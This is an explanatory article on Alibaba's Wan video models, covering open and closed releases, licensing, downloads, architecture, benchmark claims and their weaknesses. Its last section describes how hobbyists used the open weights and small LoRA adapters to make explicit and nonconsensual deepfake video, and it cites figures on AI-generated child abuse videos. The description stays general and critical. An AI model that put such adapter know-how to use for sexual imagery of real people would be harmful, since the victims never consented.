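# Alibaba's Wan video models: open release, adoption, misuse and Chinese regulation

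## What is Wan, which versions can be downloaded, and who uses them?

Wan, known in Chinese as Tongyi Wanxiang, is a family of AI models that make videos. A user types a description of a scene or supplies a still picture to animate, and the model produces a clip a few seconds long. The models are developed by Tongyi Lab, a research laboratory of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and the company's cloud computing arm, Alibaba Cloud, sells access to them. Alibaba released six numbered generations between February 2025 and August 2026, from Wan 2.1 to Wan 3.0. Anyone can download the first two, but Alibaba has offered the other four only as hosted services.

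A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model does its job. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights. People with suitable hardware can then copy the model, run it at home and train it further on their own examples. The developer cannot see their prompts or videos, and it cannot recall the copies. With a hosted service, the weights stay on the company's computers. Users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), and the company can refuse a request, check the clip before delivering it, close the account or retire the model.

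Alibaba has offered Wan 2.2 both as a free download and through a paid API, at two cents per second of low-resolution video according to *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. So a filter on Alibaba's website doesn't affect a copy on somebody's desktop.

### From an image service to Wan 2.1

The name is older than the video models. On 7 July 2023, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Alibaba Cloud (2023) unveiled Tongyi Wanxiang ("Wanxiang" means "tens of thousands of images"), a service for generating still images, and opened it to enterprise customers in China for beta testing. The company intended it for e-commerce, gaming, design and advertising firms. The service took prompts in Chinese or English and produced pictures in styles including watercolour, Chinese painting and 3D cartoons. It could also make variations on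 an existing picture, or repaint one picture in the style of another while keeping its content.

The service ran on an Alibaba model named Composer. *Alibaba Cloud Launches Generative AI Text-to-Image Model*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, describes it as a text-to-image diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains. Composer added control over particular features of the picture, such as its layout and palette. The model was proprietary, and customers reached the service through Alibaba's website.

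Tongyi Wanxiang's video generation became more widely known in January 2025, when Alibaba Cloud announced its newest version, "Wanx 2.1". According to Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud Unveiled Wanx 2.1*, it was the first video generation model that could generate both Chinese and English text in its clips, which is useful for making advertisements. It was still a hosted service, free on the Chinese website and available to developers through Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's platform for renting out models.

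The plan to publish the weights became public on 20 February 2025 in a post on X, which PetaPixel's *Alibaba Makes AI Video Generator Wan 2.1 Free to Use* (2025) reproduces. The post still called the model "WanX 2.1". The X had been dropped from the name by the time the weights and the code for running them were released, on 25 February according to the release notes of Wan (2025). Alibaba formally announced the release the next day. The old spelling survives in some places, such as the file names of AccVideo, an outside project that adapted the model in its first months.

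Alibaba (2025) released four models. Two are text-to-video models, which make a clip from a written prompt alone. One has 14 billion parameters (individual weights) and the other has 1.3 billion. The remaining two are image-to-video models, which use a still picture as the start of the clip. Both have 14 billion parameters, but one produces video at 480p, roughly the sharpness of an old television picture, and the other at 720p, the lower grade of high definition.

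The small model probably mattered as much for adoption as the large ones. It needs 8.19 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to the Wan Team's technical report, *Wan* (2025), and many gaming cards have that much. Alibaba estimated that the model would take around four minutes to make five seconds of 480p video on a standard personal laptop.

Alibaba said it opened these models because training a video model takes immense computing power and a great deal of data, and open access would let more businesses make video at a price they could afford. In the technical report, it also said it hoped to give universities good models to work on.

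### The releases, open and closed

In May 2025 Alibaba added another open model to this generation, Wan 2.1-VACE, which can both create and edit video. Wan 2.2 followed in July. The table lists the main generations, with clip lengths from Alibaba and its model pages.

| Version | Date | Main new ability | Longest clip | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | Hosted January 2025; weights 25 February 2025 | Chinese and English lettering in the video | About 5 seconds | Yes |
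| Wan 2.2 | 28 July 2025 | Finer control of lighting, colour and camera angle | 5 seconds | Yes |
| Wan 2.5 (preview) | September 2025 | Sound that matches the picture | 10 seconds | No |
| Wan 2.6 | 16 December 2025 | New scenes starring a person from an uploaded video, with their voice | 15 seconds | No |
| Wan 2.7 | 3 April 2026 | Editing of existing video by written instruction | 15 seconds | No |
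| Wan 3.0 | Beta 6 August 2026; full launch 24 August 2026 | Documents and slide decks as input | 30 seconds | No |

Wan 2.2 came as three models. Alibaba Cloud (2025) described a text-to-video model and an image-to-video model, each with 27 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active at any one step, and a smaller model with 5 billion parameters that does both. The large text-to-video model is free to download, but following the basic instructions on its official page, Wan-AI's *Wan2.2 T2V A14B*, requires a graphics processor with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, which in practice means data-centre hardware. The 5-billion-parameter model is meant for home use and makes five seconds of 720p video in under nine minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

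Alibaba did not offer the next generation, Wan 2.5, for download. It announced the model at its Apsara conference, which Fintech News Hong Kong's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils New AI Models and Upgrades at Apsara 2025* (2025) covered on 24 September. Alibaba Cloud's *Commercial Launch of Wan2.5-Preview* (2025) advertises synchronised audio and ten-second clips. Alibaba published no technical report this time. The Decoder's *Alibabas Wan2.5-Preview lets users turn photos and text prompts into videos* noted that the model was not open source and that Alibaba had not responded to requests to release the code. Customers could instead take a monthly subscription from $6.50 or pay between 5 and 15 cents per second through the API.

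The later launches follow the same pattern. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.6 Series Enabling Everyone to Star in Videos* (2025) and *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7-Video to Elevate Creators from Executors to Directors* direct users to Model Studio and Wan's website, with access through its Qwen app to follow, and mention no download. The date of Wan 2.7 comes from gmt8press' *Alibaba Cloud releases Wan2.7-Video video generation model*.

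Wan 3.0 opened for public testing on 6 August 2026, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技, *阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型*, 2026). It accepts Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and can turn a lesson plan or a business report into video. According to The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn*, it costs from 5 cents per second at 480p to 20 cents at 1080p, so a 30-second clip at the highest quality costs six dollars. The Next Web also reported that the model's weights were closed and that Wan 2.2 was still the last flagship model whose weights Alibaba had released.

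By late August 2026, Alibaba had not published the weights of any Wan version above 2.2, though companies sometimes release a model's weights months after they start selling it. In April, *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported that newer versions were available on Civitai, a commercial platform for AI images and video, but not on Hugging Face, the main public site for model downloads. On 20 August, Atlas Cloud (2026) counted 27 model repositories on Wan's official Hugging Face page and 6 code repositories on its GitHub page, none with a version number above 2.2. Atlas Cloud sells hosted models and so has an interest in telling people they need one, but anybody could repeat the count, and The Next Web reached the same conclusion.

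Alibaba still publishes weights, but now for specialised models. Wan-Dancer, which animates a dancer to music, came out in July 2026. On 7 August, one day after the Wan 3.0 beta began, Wang, Hu and colleagues released a model that transfers the movements in one video to a character in a picture (*Wan-Animate-2*, 2026). Its repository has "Wan2.2" in its name, and its default settings are for eight data-centre processors. Both releases are substantial, but neither is a general video model that matches the ones Alibaba sells.

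Alibaba gave no reason for the change in its launch posts for Wan 2.5, 2.6 or 2.7, and The Next Web reported none for Wan 3.0. An undated post by AI Productivity, however, says the company publicly confirmed that it would continue to open-source new versions of Wan. *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, an April 2026 article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, says Chinese AI companies in general are making this change because their teams need to make money. That may well be right, but it is the commentators' interpretation of the industry, not a statement by Alibaba about Wan.

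### What the licence allows, and what Alibaba kept back

Alibaba released Wan 2.1 and 2.2 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence that long predates generative AI. It lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models for free, including commercially. Anyone who redistributes them must include the licence text, keep existing notices and mark changed files. The licence is irrevocable for people who follow its terms, so they keep those rights even though Alibaba has since turned to hosted services.

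The model page adds some terms. Wan-AI, the account through which Alibaba publishes the models, claims no rights over the videos people make and holds users fully accountable for what they do. Users must not share content that breaks the law, harms people, spreads misinformation or targets vulnerable groups. The page refers readers to the licence for the complete list of restrictions, but the standard Apache text has no such list. It covers copyright, patents, trademarks and liability, so any legal weight the page's restrictions have doesn't come from the licence.

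Alibaba calls these releases "open source", and the Wan Team's technical report promises to open the whole series, "including source code and all models". "Open-weight" is the more accurate term. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Wan* (2026) covers Wan 2.2, which it dates to May 2025, two months too early. It lists the weights, an approved licence and a preprint as available, but reports no training code, since the public repository only runs the finished model. It also reports no information about the hardware and no explicit description of where the training data came from.

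The last gap concerns where the training data came from. The technical report on Wan 2.1 explains in detail how the team assembled billions of images and videos, discarded about half of the initial collection with automatic filters, sorted material into 100 clusters and had people score samples from one to five. But it covers the data's origin in only half a sentence, which mentions "internal copyrighted sources and publicly accessible data". An outside developer can therefore run Wan and train it further but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and film-makers cannot find out whether their work was used to train it.

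### Downloads, derived models and commercial use

The largest figure for Wan's uptake comes from Alibaba itself. Alibaba Cloud reported that the Wan 2.1 models and VACE were downloaded over 5.4 million times from Hugging Face and ModelScope, Alibaba's distribution platform, in the about five months to 29 July 2025.

A year later interest in the open models was still considerable, although Alibaba had by then sold three newer generations. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face from 29 July 2026, lists these downloads over 30 days:

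| Model | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion parameters, text or image to video | 166,000 |
| Wan 2.2, large image-to-video | 130,000 |
| Wan 2.2, large text-to-video | 109,000 |
| Wan 2.2, speech-to-video | 74,200 |

The downloads total roughly 480,000 in a month. The smallest model leads, probably because it is the one that fits on a home computer. The article also speculates about the design of Wan 3.0, which had not yet appeared, but the download counts don't depend on that speculation.

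These figures count file requests rather than users. They can overstate the number of users, because a rented server that starts from scratch each day may download the same model every time, and a student who tries all four models is counted four times. They can also understate it, because a website operator can download Wan once and serve thousands of customers with it, and copies on other sites aren't counted. Hugging Face gives no figure for Wan-Animate-2 and says it does not track the downloads.

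The download count for a single repository can greatly understate a model's use. In August 2026, the original Hugging Face repository for the large text-to-video model showed 9,072 downloads for the previous month, compared with 109,000 for the repository in the table. Both hold the same model, but the more popular one packages it for Diffusers, a programming library that fetches the files automatically when a developer names the model in code. This probably accounts for much of the twelvefold gap.

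There is also no reliable total for models derived from Wan. Alibaba's February 2025 announcement, made a day after Wan's weights became public, mentions more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, but that figure refers to Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models.

Better evidence of real use comes from the tools and research built around the open versions. ComfyUI is a popular program for running image and video models on one's own machine by connecting blocks on a screen. ComfyUI Wiki's *Wan Video Family* lists Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2, Wan-Dancer and Wan-Animate-2, and notes that Wan 2.1 supports GGUF, a compressed file format that helps large models fit on graphics cards with less memory. Wan 2.5 is also in ComfyUI, but only through "partner nodes", blocks that send the request to the hosted service. Two readers commented on the announcement to ask whether a local version would follow.

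Researchers outside Alibaba have also built on the weights. *WanVideo comfy*, a collection of Wan models converted for ComfyUI, links to about a dozen such projects. Among them, AniSora specialises in anime, Phantom keeps a person or object recognisable from reference pictures, and ATI lets the user steer movement by drawing paths. Phantom and ATI come from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which sells a closed video model that competes with Alibaba's.

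Hobbyists started using Wan 2.1 right away. They included makers of pornography, who adopted it within about 24 hours, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*.

Reports of commercial use concern the hosted models, mostly Wan 3.0. Citing Reuters, eWeek's *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents* lists advertising, short dramas, tourism promotion and music videos among its uses since the beta began. Short dramas are serials for phone screens, with episodes of a minute or two, and are a large business in China. The trade journalist 文少 (2026), in *阿里巴巴推出视频大模型Wan3.0*, describes the model as already part of large-scale production in short drama, film and advertising, with several outside video platforms offering it from launch day. The two lists of uses are so alike that both probably come from Alibaba. It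 seems safe to believe that studios are paying for Wan 3.0, but neither account names a client or gives the number of studios, the volume of work or the share of their output made with the model.

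## How does Wan make a video, and how good was it?

Wan makes a video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, as Alibaba's 2023 image service did with still pictures. A five-second clip from Wan 2.1 has 81 frames, which at 1280×720 contain about 224 million colour values. Because that much data is difficult to process, Wan does most of its work on a much smaller, compressed form of the clip, called a latent.

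Wan 2.1 has three main parts. An autoencoder converts video to a latent and back, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a diffusion transformer turns noise into the latent of a new video. The Wan Team's technical report describes each in detail.

### From prompt to clip

The autoencoder shrinks the height and width of every frame by a factor of 8 and the number of frames by a factor of about 4. The first frame becomes one latent frame, and so does each later group of four. But each position in the latent holds 16 numbers (channels), while a pixel has three, for red, green and blue. The 81 frames become a grid of 21×90×160 positions, which hold about 4.8 million numbers, 46 times fewer than in the original clip.

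The autoencoder is also "causal", meaning that the compressed form of a frame depends on earlier frames but not later ones. It can therefore process a long video without running out of memory, by working in chunks of up to four frames and carrying over a few results from one chunk to the next. It has only 127 million parameters. In the Wan Team's tests on the same hardware, it reconstructed video 2.5 times as fast as the autoencoder of HunyuanVideo, an open model from Tencent.

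The text encoder is umT5, a language model with 5.3 billion parameters that handles both Chinese and English. The team also tried two larger models of the kind used in chatbots, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, but umT5 gave a lower training error. One likely reason is that umT5 relates each word to the whole sentence, while the other two relate it only to the words before it.

The team trained Wan on long, detailed captions, but people tend to write short prompts, so a separate language model, Qwen2.5-Plus, often expands the prompt before it reaches the encoder. In one of the team's examples, a single sentence about a motor-boat chasing dolphins became a paragraph with a driver in a life jacket, a bright blue sky and a tracking shot. This rewriting considerably affects the benchmark scores below.

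To train the transformer, the team took the latent of a real clip, x₁, and a block of random noise of the same size, x₀, and mixed them:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

Here t ranges from 0, where the mixture is pure noise, to 1, where it is the clip. The transformer receives the mixture, t and the encoded prompt, and predicts x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the clip. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the true direction. This method is called flow matching.

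For example, if one number in the latent is 3 in the clip and −1 in the noise, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.25×3 + 0.75×(−1) = 0. The correct prediction is 3 − (−1) = 4. Applying it over the remaining three quarters of the way gives 0 + 0.75×4 = 3, the value in the clip.

Wan generates a video in about 50 short steps, though one would be enough if its predictions were perfect. Many different clips could follow from the same noisy mixture and prompt, and a network trained on squared error predicts something like their average. So at each step, Wan moves the latent a short way in the predicted direction, then makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner result. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the finished latent into frames.

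### Why resolution is expensive

Before the transformer's first layer, the model groups the latent positions into two-by-two squares, called tokens. In each layer, an operation called attention relates every token to every other token in the clip. This helps keep a face consistent from the first frame to the last, but it also makes the amount of computation grow with the square of the number of tokens.

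| | 832×480 | 1280×720 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent positions, 81 frames | 21×60×104 | 21×90×160 |
| Tokens | 21×30×52 = 32,760 | 21×45×80 = 75,600 |
| Pairs of tokens for attention | 1.07 billion | 5.72 billion |

The larger clip has 2.31 times as many tokens. Attention computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, so it rises about 5.3 times. The rest of the transformer's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the total rises between 2.3 and 5.3 times. Longer clips also have more tokens. A ten-second clip of 161 frames at 1280×720 would have 147,600 tokens, and attention would take almost four times as much computation as for a five-second clip at the same resolution.

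The small model fits in 8.19 gigabytes of graphics memory partly because it works at 480p and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Its video transformer and autoencoder are also small. At two bytes per weight, the transformer's 1.3 billion weights take up 2.6 gigabytes and the autoencoder another quarter of a gigabyte, which leaves about five gigabytes for intermediate results. The text encoder is four times the size of the transformer and would need 10.6 gigabytes at the same precision, which is more than the total. But it has to process the prompt only once, so it can run in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card. The 8.19-gigabyte figure must depend on this or something similar, such as a compressed encoder.

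### Starting from a picture

For image-to-video, Wan places the user's picture in the first frame and fills the remaining frames with zeros. The autoencoder compresses this clip, and the transformer receives the result along with the noisy latent and a mask of ones and zeros that marks which frames to keep and which to generate. Each latent position has 36 channels instead of 16, with 16 for the noisy latent, 16 for the picture and 4 for the mask. The mask needs 4 channels because one latent frame stands for four frames of video.

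The mask is one more input and doesn't lock the first frame in place. The transformer learned in training to preserve whatever the mask marks. A second network, CLIP, supplies a general description of what the picture contains, which helps keep the later frames consistent with the picture. The team also discarded training clips whose first frame looked too different from the rest, because the model learned poorly from them.

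Wan can also fill in the movement between the first and last frames if the mask keeps both, or continue a video if the mask keeps its opening seconds.

### What Wan 2.2 and 2.5 changed

Wan 2.1 uses the same transformer for all 50 or so steps. The early steps fix the layout of a scene while the latent is still mostly noise, and the late ones sharpen detail. The large Wan 2.2 models divide this work between two transformers of about 14 billion parameters each, called experts. *Mixture of Video Experts* explains that one handles the noisier inputs and the other takes over after a certain time step.

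Only one expert runs at a time, so each step takes about as much computation as in the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1. But the user has to store both experts, which together have 27 billion weights, or 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. This largely explains why the basic instructions call for an 80-gigabyte card. The separate 5-billion-parameter model doesn't use two experts.

Wan 2.5 added speech and other sound, generated together with the picture. The downloadable text-to-video and image-to-video models produce silent clips. Wan 2.5 has no technical report, so outsiders don't know how the network produces the sound.

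### Did Wan lead VBench?

When Alibaba released the weights in February 2025, it said Wan 2.1 ranked first on VBench, a public benchmark that scores video models on 16 dimensions. Seven measure the quality of the picture and movement. The other nine, which make up the semantic score, measure how well the video matches the prompt. Wan scored 86.22 and OpenAI's Sora scored 84.28.

VBench's published constants weight quality at 4 and the semantic score, which measures agreement with the prompt, at 1. The scoring code on Hugging Face divides the weighted sum by 5. Wan therefore scores (4×86.67 + 84.44)/5 = 86.22 and Sora scores (4×85.51 + 79.35)/5 = 84.28, a lead of 1.94 points for Wan. Wan's 1.16-point advantage in quality contributes 0.93 of that lead. Its 5.09-point advantage in the semantic score contributes 1.02, slightly more than half, despite the low weight.

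Nearly all of Wan's lead over Sora on quality comes from "dynamic degree", which measures how much movement the clips contain. Wan scored 94.26 and Sora 79.91. On the other six quality dimensions combined, the two models were practically level. Sora's movement was smoother, and Wan's clips flickered less.

There is a bigger problem with the comparison. The leaderboard of VBench records who generated the clips for each entry, and it has several entries for Wan:

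| Entry | Clips made by | Date | Quality | Semantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, hosted | Wan Team | 8 January 2025 | 85.64 | 80.95 | 84.70 |
| Sora, hosted | VBench | 14 January 2025 | 85.51 | 79.35 | 84.28 |
| Wan 2.1, hosted | Wan Team | 24 February 2025 | 86.67 | 84.44 | 86.22 |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3B download | Wan Team | 13 March 2025 | 85.30 | 80.09 | 84.26 |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3B download | VBench | 3 May 2025 | 85.23 | 75.65 | 83.31 |
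| Wan 2.1, 14B download | VBench | 25 July 2025 | 85.59 | 76.11 | 83.69 |
| Wan 2.2, large download, prompts rewritten | VBench | 18 February 2026 | 85.42 | 79.50 | 84.23 |
| Wan 2.2, large download, prompts not rewritten | VBench | 18 February 2026 | 85.03 | 72.92 | 82.61 |

The January and February scores come from separate submissions. Alizila reported the first score, 84.70, when the hosted service launched. The Wan Team submitted new clips seven weeks later and scored 1.52 points higher, improving in both quality and agreement with the prompt. Neither entry shows whether the team had changed the model, the prompts or both.

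Both submissions went through Alibaba's hosted service. The technical report gives 86.22 as the score of "Wan 14B", and Alibaba used that score to advertise the models it was giving away. But when VBench's own staff ran the downloadable 14B model, it scored 83.69, below Sora's score.

Part of the gap probably comes from the prompts. VBench tested the same Wan 2.2 weights with and without rewritten prompts, and rewriting alone added 1.62 points, mostly in the semantic score. The small Wan 2.1 model also has two entries with the same weights. The Wan Team's clips scored almost a point higher than VBench's, and nearly all of the difference was semantic. The hosted model may also have been better than the published one, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

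Wan led VBench in February 2025 with clips that its developers had made on their own service. Two other models overtook it in April. Among the entries that VBench generated itself, the downloadable Wan models rank just behind Sora and further behind Google's Veo 3 (85.06), but ahead of every other downloadable model. That result is less impressive than the one Alibaba advertised, but still very good for a free model.

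### Alibaba's own tests

The Wan Team also built its own benchmark, Wan-Bench, with 14 dimensions. Wan 14B came first with 0.724, and Sora came second with 0.700. Wan 14B had the best score on only three dimensions: keeping people and objects consistent, obeying physics, and placing objects correctly. It came last of the seven models in imitating artistic styles and second to last in avoiding deformed human bodies.

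Wan comes out ahead overall because of how the dimensions are weighted. The team collected more than 5,000 human judgements on pairs of videos and gave more weight to the dimensions whose scores best matched those judgements. This is sensible, since viewers care about some dimensions more than others. But with equal weights, Sora leads by 0.717 to 0.715. Alibaba also chose the prompts, gathered the judgements behind the weights and used its own Qwen2-VL model to score many of the dimensions, so a lead that depends on the weighting is weak evidence that Wan is better.

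The same report gives results from more than 20 people who compared Wan 14B directly with other models on over 700 tasks. It names Runway but anonymizes three Chinese competitors as CN-TopA, CN-TopB and CN-TopC.

| Wan 14B against | CN-TopA | CN-TopB | CN-TopC | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 30.6% | 15.9% | 27.8% | 48.1% |
| Motion quality | 16.1% | 9.7% | 14.9% | 40.3% |
| Agreement with the prompt | 46.0% | 57.9% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
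| Overall | 44.0% | 44.0% | 48.9% | 67.6% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. The team titled the table "Win rate gap", which suggests wins minus losses. If so, Wan was ahead in every cell, and a gap of 44 points without ties would mean that it won 72% of the comparisons and lost 28%. But the note below the table defines the figures as the share of all comparisons that Wan won. By that definition, unless there were many ties, Wan lost overall to all three Chinese models, and on motion it lost to one of them about nine times out of ten.

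The gap reading seems more likely because it fits better with the team's statement that Wan 14B "consistently excels" in visual quality. It also fits the image-to-video results, which have the same title and a similar note. There, Wan's figure for agreement with the prompt against one competitor is 4.2%. That would be an odd result to describe as favourable if it were a plain win rate, although a large number of ties, which the table doesn't report, could explain it. The human comparisons are weak evidence as long as the definition contradicts the title.

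Alibaba disclosed less about Wan 2.2. According to *Mixture of Video Experts*, the company published only the large models' results on Wan-Bench 2.0, a new version of its own test, and did not explain the test's categories or units.

### What independent voters preferred

Video arenas avoid some of these problems. A visitor sees two clips made from the same prompt or picture, without knowing which models made them, and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Ratings from different leaderboards aren't comparable, and voters may prefer a clip that follows the prompt less closely.

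Wan 2.2 did well among open models at first. After the software company Lightricks opened the weights of its LTX-2 model, Aigazine reported that two versions of LTX-2 led the open-weight models in the arena run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with ratings of 1,198 and 1,195. The large Wan 2.2 was third with 1,130, still ahead of HunyuanVideo. At those ratings, Wan 2.2 would win about 40% of its comparisons with LTX-2.

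Wan has since fallen further behind. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed three versions of LTX as the leading open-weight models for silent text-to-video. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had no Wan model among the top three open-weight models for silent image-to-video. MiniMax H3, from another Chinese company, ranked first among them. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reports that H3 also ranked first in video editing, ahead of the closed models, but that MiniMax did not release its high-resolution module.

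The closed versions are competitive, but there are large differences between generations. In March 2026, the best Alibaba entry on the text-to-video board of Arena (2026), a separate voting site, was eighth with a score of 1,347, 34 points behind the leader. CodeSOTA (2026) identifies it as Wan 2.6. On Artificial Analysis' board for image-to-video with sound, Wan 2.6 was 30th of 31 models in August, with 893. Wan 2.7 tied for seventh with three other models, at 1,085. Another Alibaba model, HappyHorse-1.1, scored higher than both, at 1,106.

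Wan 3.0 started higher, entering Arena's video board in the top three in the first week of September, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. IT之家 reported that by the week of 9 to 15 November it was eighth, directly behind two versions of ByteDance's Seedance.

In an October image-to-video test by the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, Wan 3.0 scored 66.63, second among Chinese models to MiniMax H3 (71.46) and ahead of Seedance 2.5 (64.63), according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). Wan was slightly better than H3 at basic tasks but well behind in practical applications. Its lead over Seedance calls for some caution, because SuperCLUE gave zero points whenever a model produced no video, and Seedance lost points on some tasks because of limits on clip length, restrictions on showing real people and content moderation.

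## How did Wan come to be used for explicit and deepfake video, and what could have limited it?

Hobbyists started making pornography with Wan 2.1 about 24 hours after its release, and they had shared dozens of short clips by the time 404 Media reported on it. Members of another community, which makes sexual images of real people without their consent, were also eager to use the model. The day after the release, one of them wrote on Telegram that Wan could handle more complicated movements than HunyuanVideo, which was then nearly three months old. The same user said someone had already made the first add-on for Wan, designed to depict a particular sex act.

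These users had experience with image generators. In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter for explicit pictures that anyone who downloaded the model could switch off. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that within months, communities had formed to make nonconsensual images with it and share their methods. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* describes a similar ecosystem around video generators, with its own guides and modified models.

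### How an adapter changes a model

The add-on was a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes what a large model produces. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying inputs by large grids of weights, called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in such a matrix, W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds BA to it, the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. Training adjusts only B and A.

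Suppose, for illustration, that W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, which makes 16 million weights. If B is 4,000×16 and A is 16×4,000, each has 64,000 weights. Their product is 4,000×4,000, so it can change every number in W, but the adapter stores only 128,000 numbers, 1/125 as many as W. At the same ratio, an adapter for a whole 14-billion-parameter model would have 112 million weights and take up 224 megabytes at two bytes each, while the model takes up 28 gigabytes.

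Wan can already generate people and their movements, so an adapter this small only has to add a particular person, style or action. It can't make arbitrary changes to W, and it wouldn't be enough to train a video model from scratch. Hobbyists can train these adapters cheaply, share them and combine them.

Kamachee and colleagues found that Civitai hosts thousands of adapters that make video models better at producing explicit material. A developer who tests only the original model therefore learns little about what people will soon be able to do with it using adapters.

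### How much explicit video comes from Wan?

Kamachee and colleagues also tried to measure which open-weight video models people use for explicit material, in a study published in December 2025 and revised in January 2026. They included every general-purpose video model on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, which gave them ten model families. They looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most offered no way to count results by model, so they settled on six Reddit communities (three for explicit material, three for other AI images and video), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models.

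For each family, they counted search results and calculated its share of the total for all the families with data. These are the shares for Wan 2.x:

| Search | Share of explicit results | Share of other results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 40.08% | 15.79% | 2.54 |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 61.96% | 41.20% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 94.08% | 90.62% | 1.04 |

The Reddit figures are limited evidence that people choose Wan especially for explicit video. Stable Video Diffusion, an older model from Stability AI, had an even larger share of the explicit results, 45.51%. The search also counted mentions of a model's name rather than videos made with it, and "Wan" is a short word that may turn up in unrelated posts.

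On Civitai, however, Wan accounted for nearly all the videos, explicit or not, so it was simply the model that most people there used. HunyuanVideo had a higher ratio, 1.48, although it accounted for less than 5% of the explicit videos. The researchers also used different search methods, finding explicit videos with keywords and the others with the site's own filter. The study is good evidence that Wan was the main open tool for explicit video on Civitai, but weaker evidence that it was unusually attractive for that purpose.

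Explicit video is also only a proxy for nonconsensual intimate imagery, which shows a real person who hasn't agreed to it. A pornographic clip of an invented adult is explicit but doesn't show a real person. The researchers didn't search for nonconsensual material, for legal and ethical reasons, and assumed that a model popular for making explicit video would also be popular for making nonconsensual imagery.

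Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, measured Wan's use more directly. For 41 days in early 2026, they collected posts from an anonymous forum where users ask others to make sexual images of people in photographs. They found 8,203 videos and used an automated detector to guess, from five frames of each, which model had made it. The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos, or about 5,500, to Wan and 7.3% to the second most common source, HunyuanVideo's family.

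The data come from one forum, and the detector may confuse similar models. The team also checked only 200 videos by hand, though over 98% of those were AI-generated sexual material. The clip lengths do fit the attribution to Wan. Clips of 5.06 to 8.06 seconds were the most common, and a standard Wan 2.1 clip of 81 frames lasts 5.06 seconds at 16 frames per second.

About 60% of the videos showed people who weren't celebrities. Wan accounted for 70.7% of these videos, compared with 61.0% of those showing celebrities. Image generators often need an adapter to reproduce a particular face, and making one takes about 20 clear photographs, which are easiest to find for famous people. Image-to-video needs only one photograph of the person.

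### Videos of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse material, identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The organisation cautions in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that the total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It adds that the spread of open-source video models "may also have contributed to this rise", but it doesn't name Wan or any other model. The figures can't show how much of the increase, if any, came from Wan.

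These figures may also be too low. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), analysts record a video as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, and realistic fakes can pass for camera footage. The foundation also reports that offenders warn each other against cloud-based models, whose operators could trace users. This helps explain why open-weight models matter here, even without evidence about Wan in particular.

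### What Alibaba did before the release

Alibaba's published account of its precautions is one sentence in the Wan Team's technical report. The team writes that it used an internal safety model to score all the training data for explicitness and filtered out "inappropriate content" based on the scores. It does not report the cut-off score, how much data it removed, or any test of whether the finished model could still produce explicit video. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and received no reply.

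They also searched the developers' documents for other precautions. For Wan, they found no attempt after training to remove the model's ability to generate explicit content, no safety evaluation, no staged release and no mention of nonconsensual imagery in the licence. Most of its competitors did little better. Four of the ten developers mentioned filtering their data, and only CogVideoX's developers mentioned testing for explicit content. None reported testing what their model would produce if fine-tuned for misuse. The researchers read only English documents, so Alibaba may have published more in Chinese.

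In a staged release, a company first offers a model as a hosted service, watches what people try to make with it, and fixes problems before publishing the weights. Alibaba could have done this, because it hosted Wan 2.1 for several weeks before the open release, but the technical report mentions no such monitoring.

One part of Wan's training may have made deepfakes easier. The team trained the model that captioned Wan's training data to recognise thousands of named celebrities, landmarks and film characters. It used a language model to collect the names, retrieved matching pictures from its database, and kept only those whose descriptions contained the right keywords. If the captioning model then named the famous people in Wan's training clips, Wan may have learned to produce their faces from their names.

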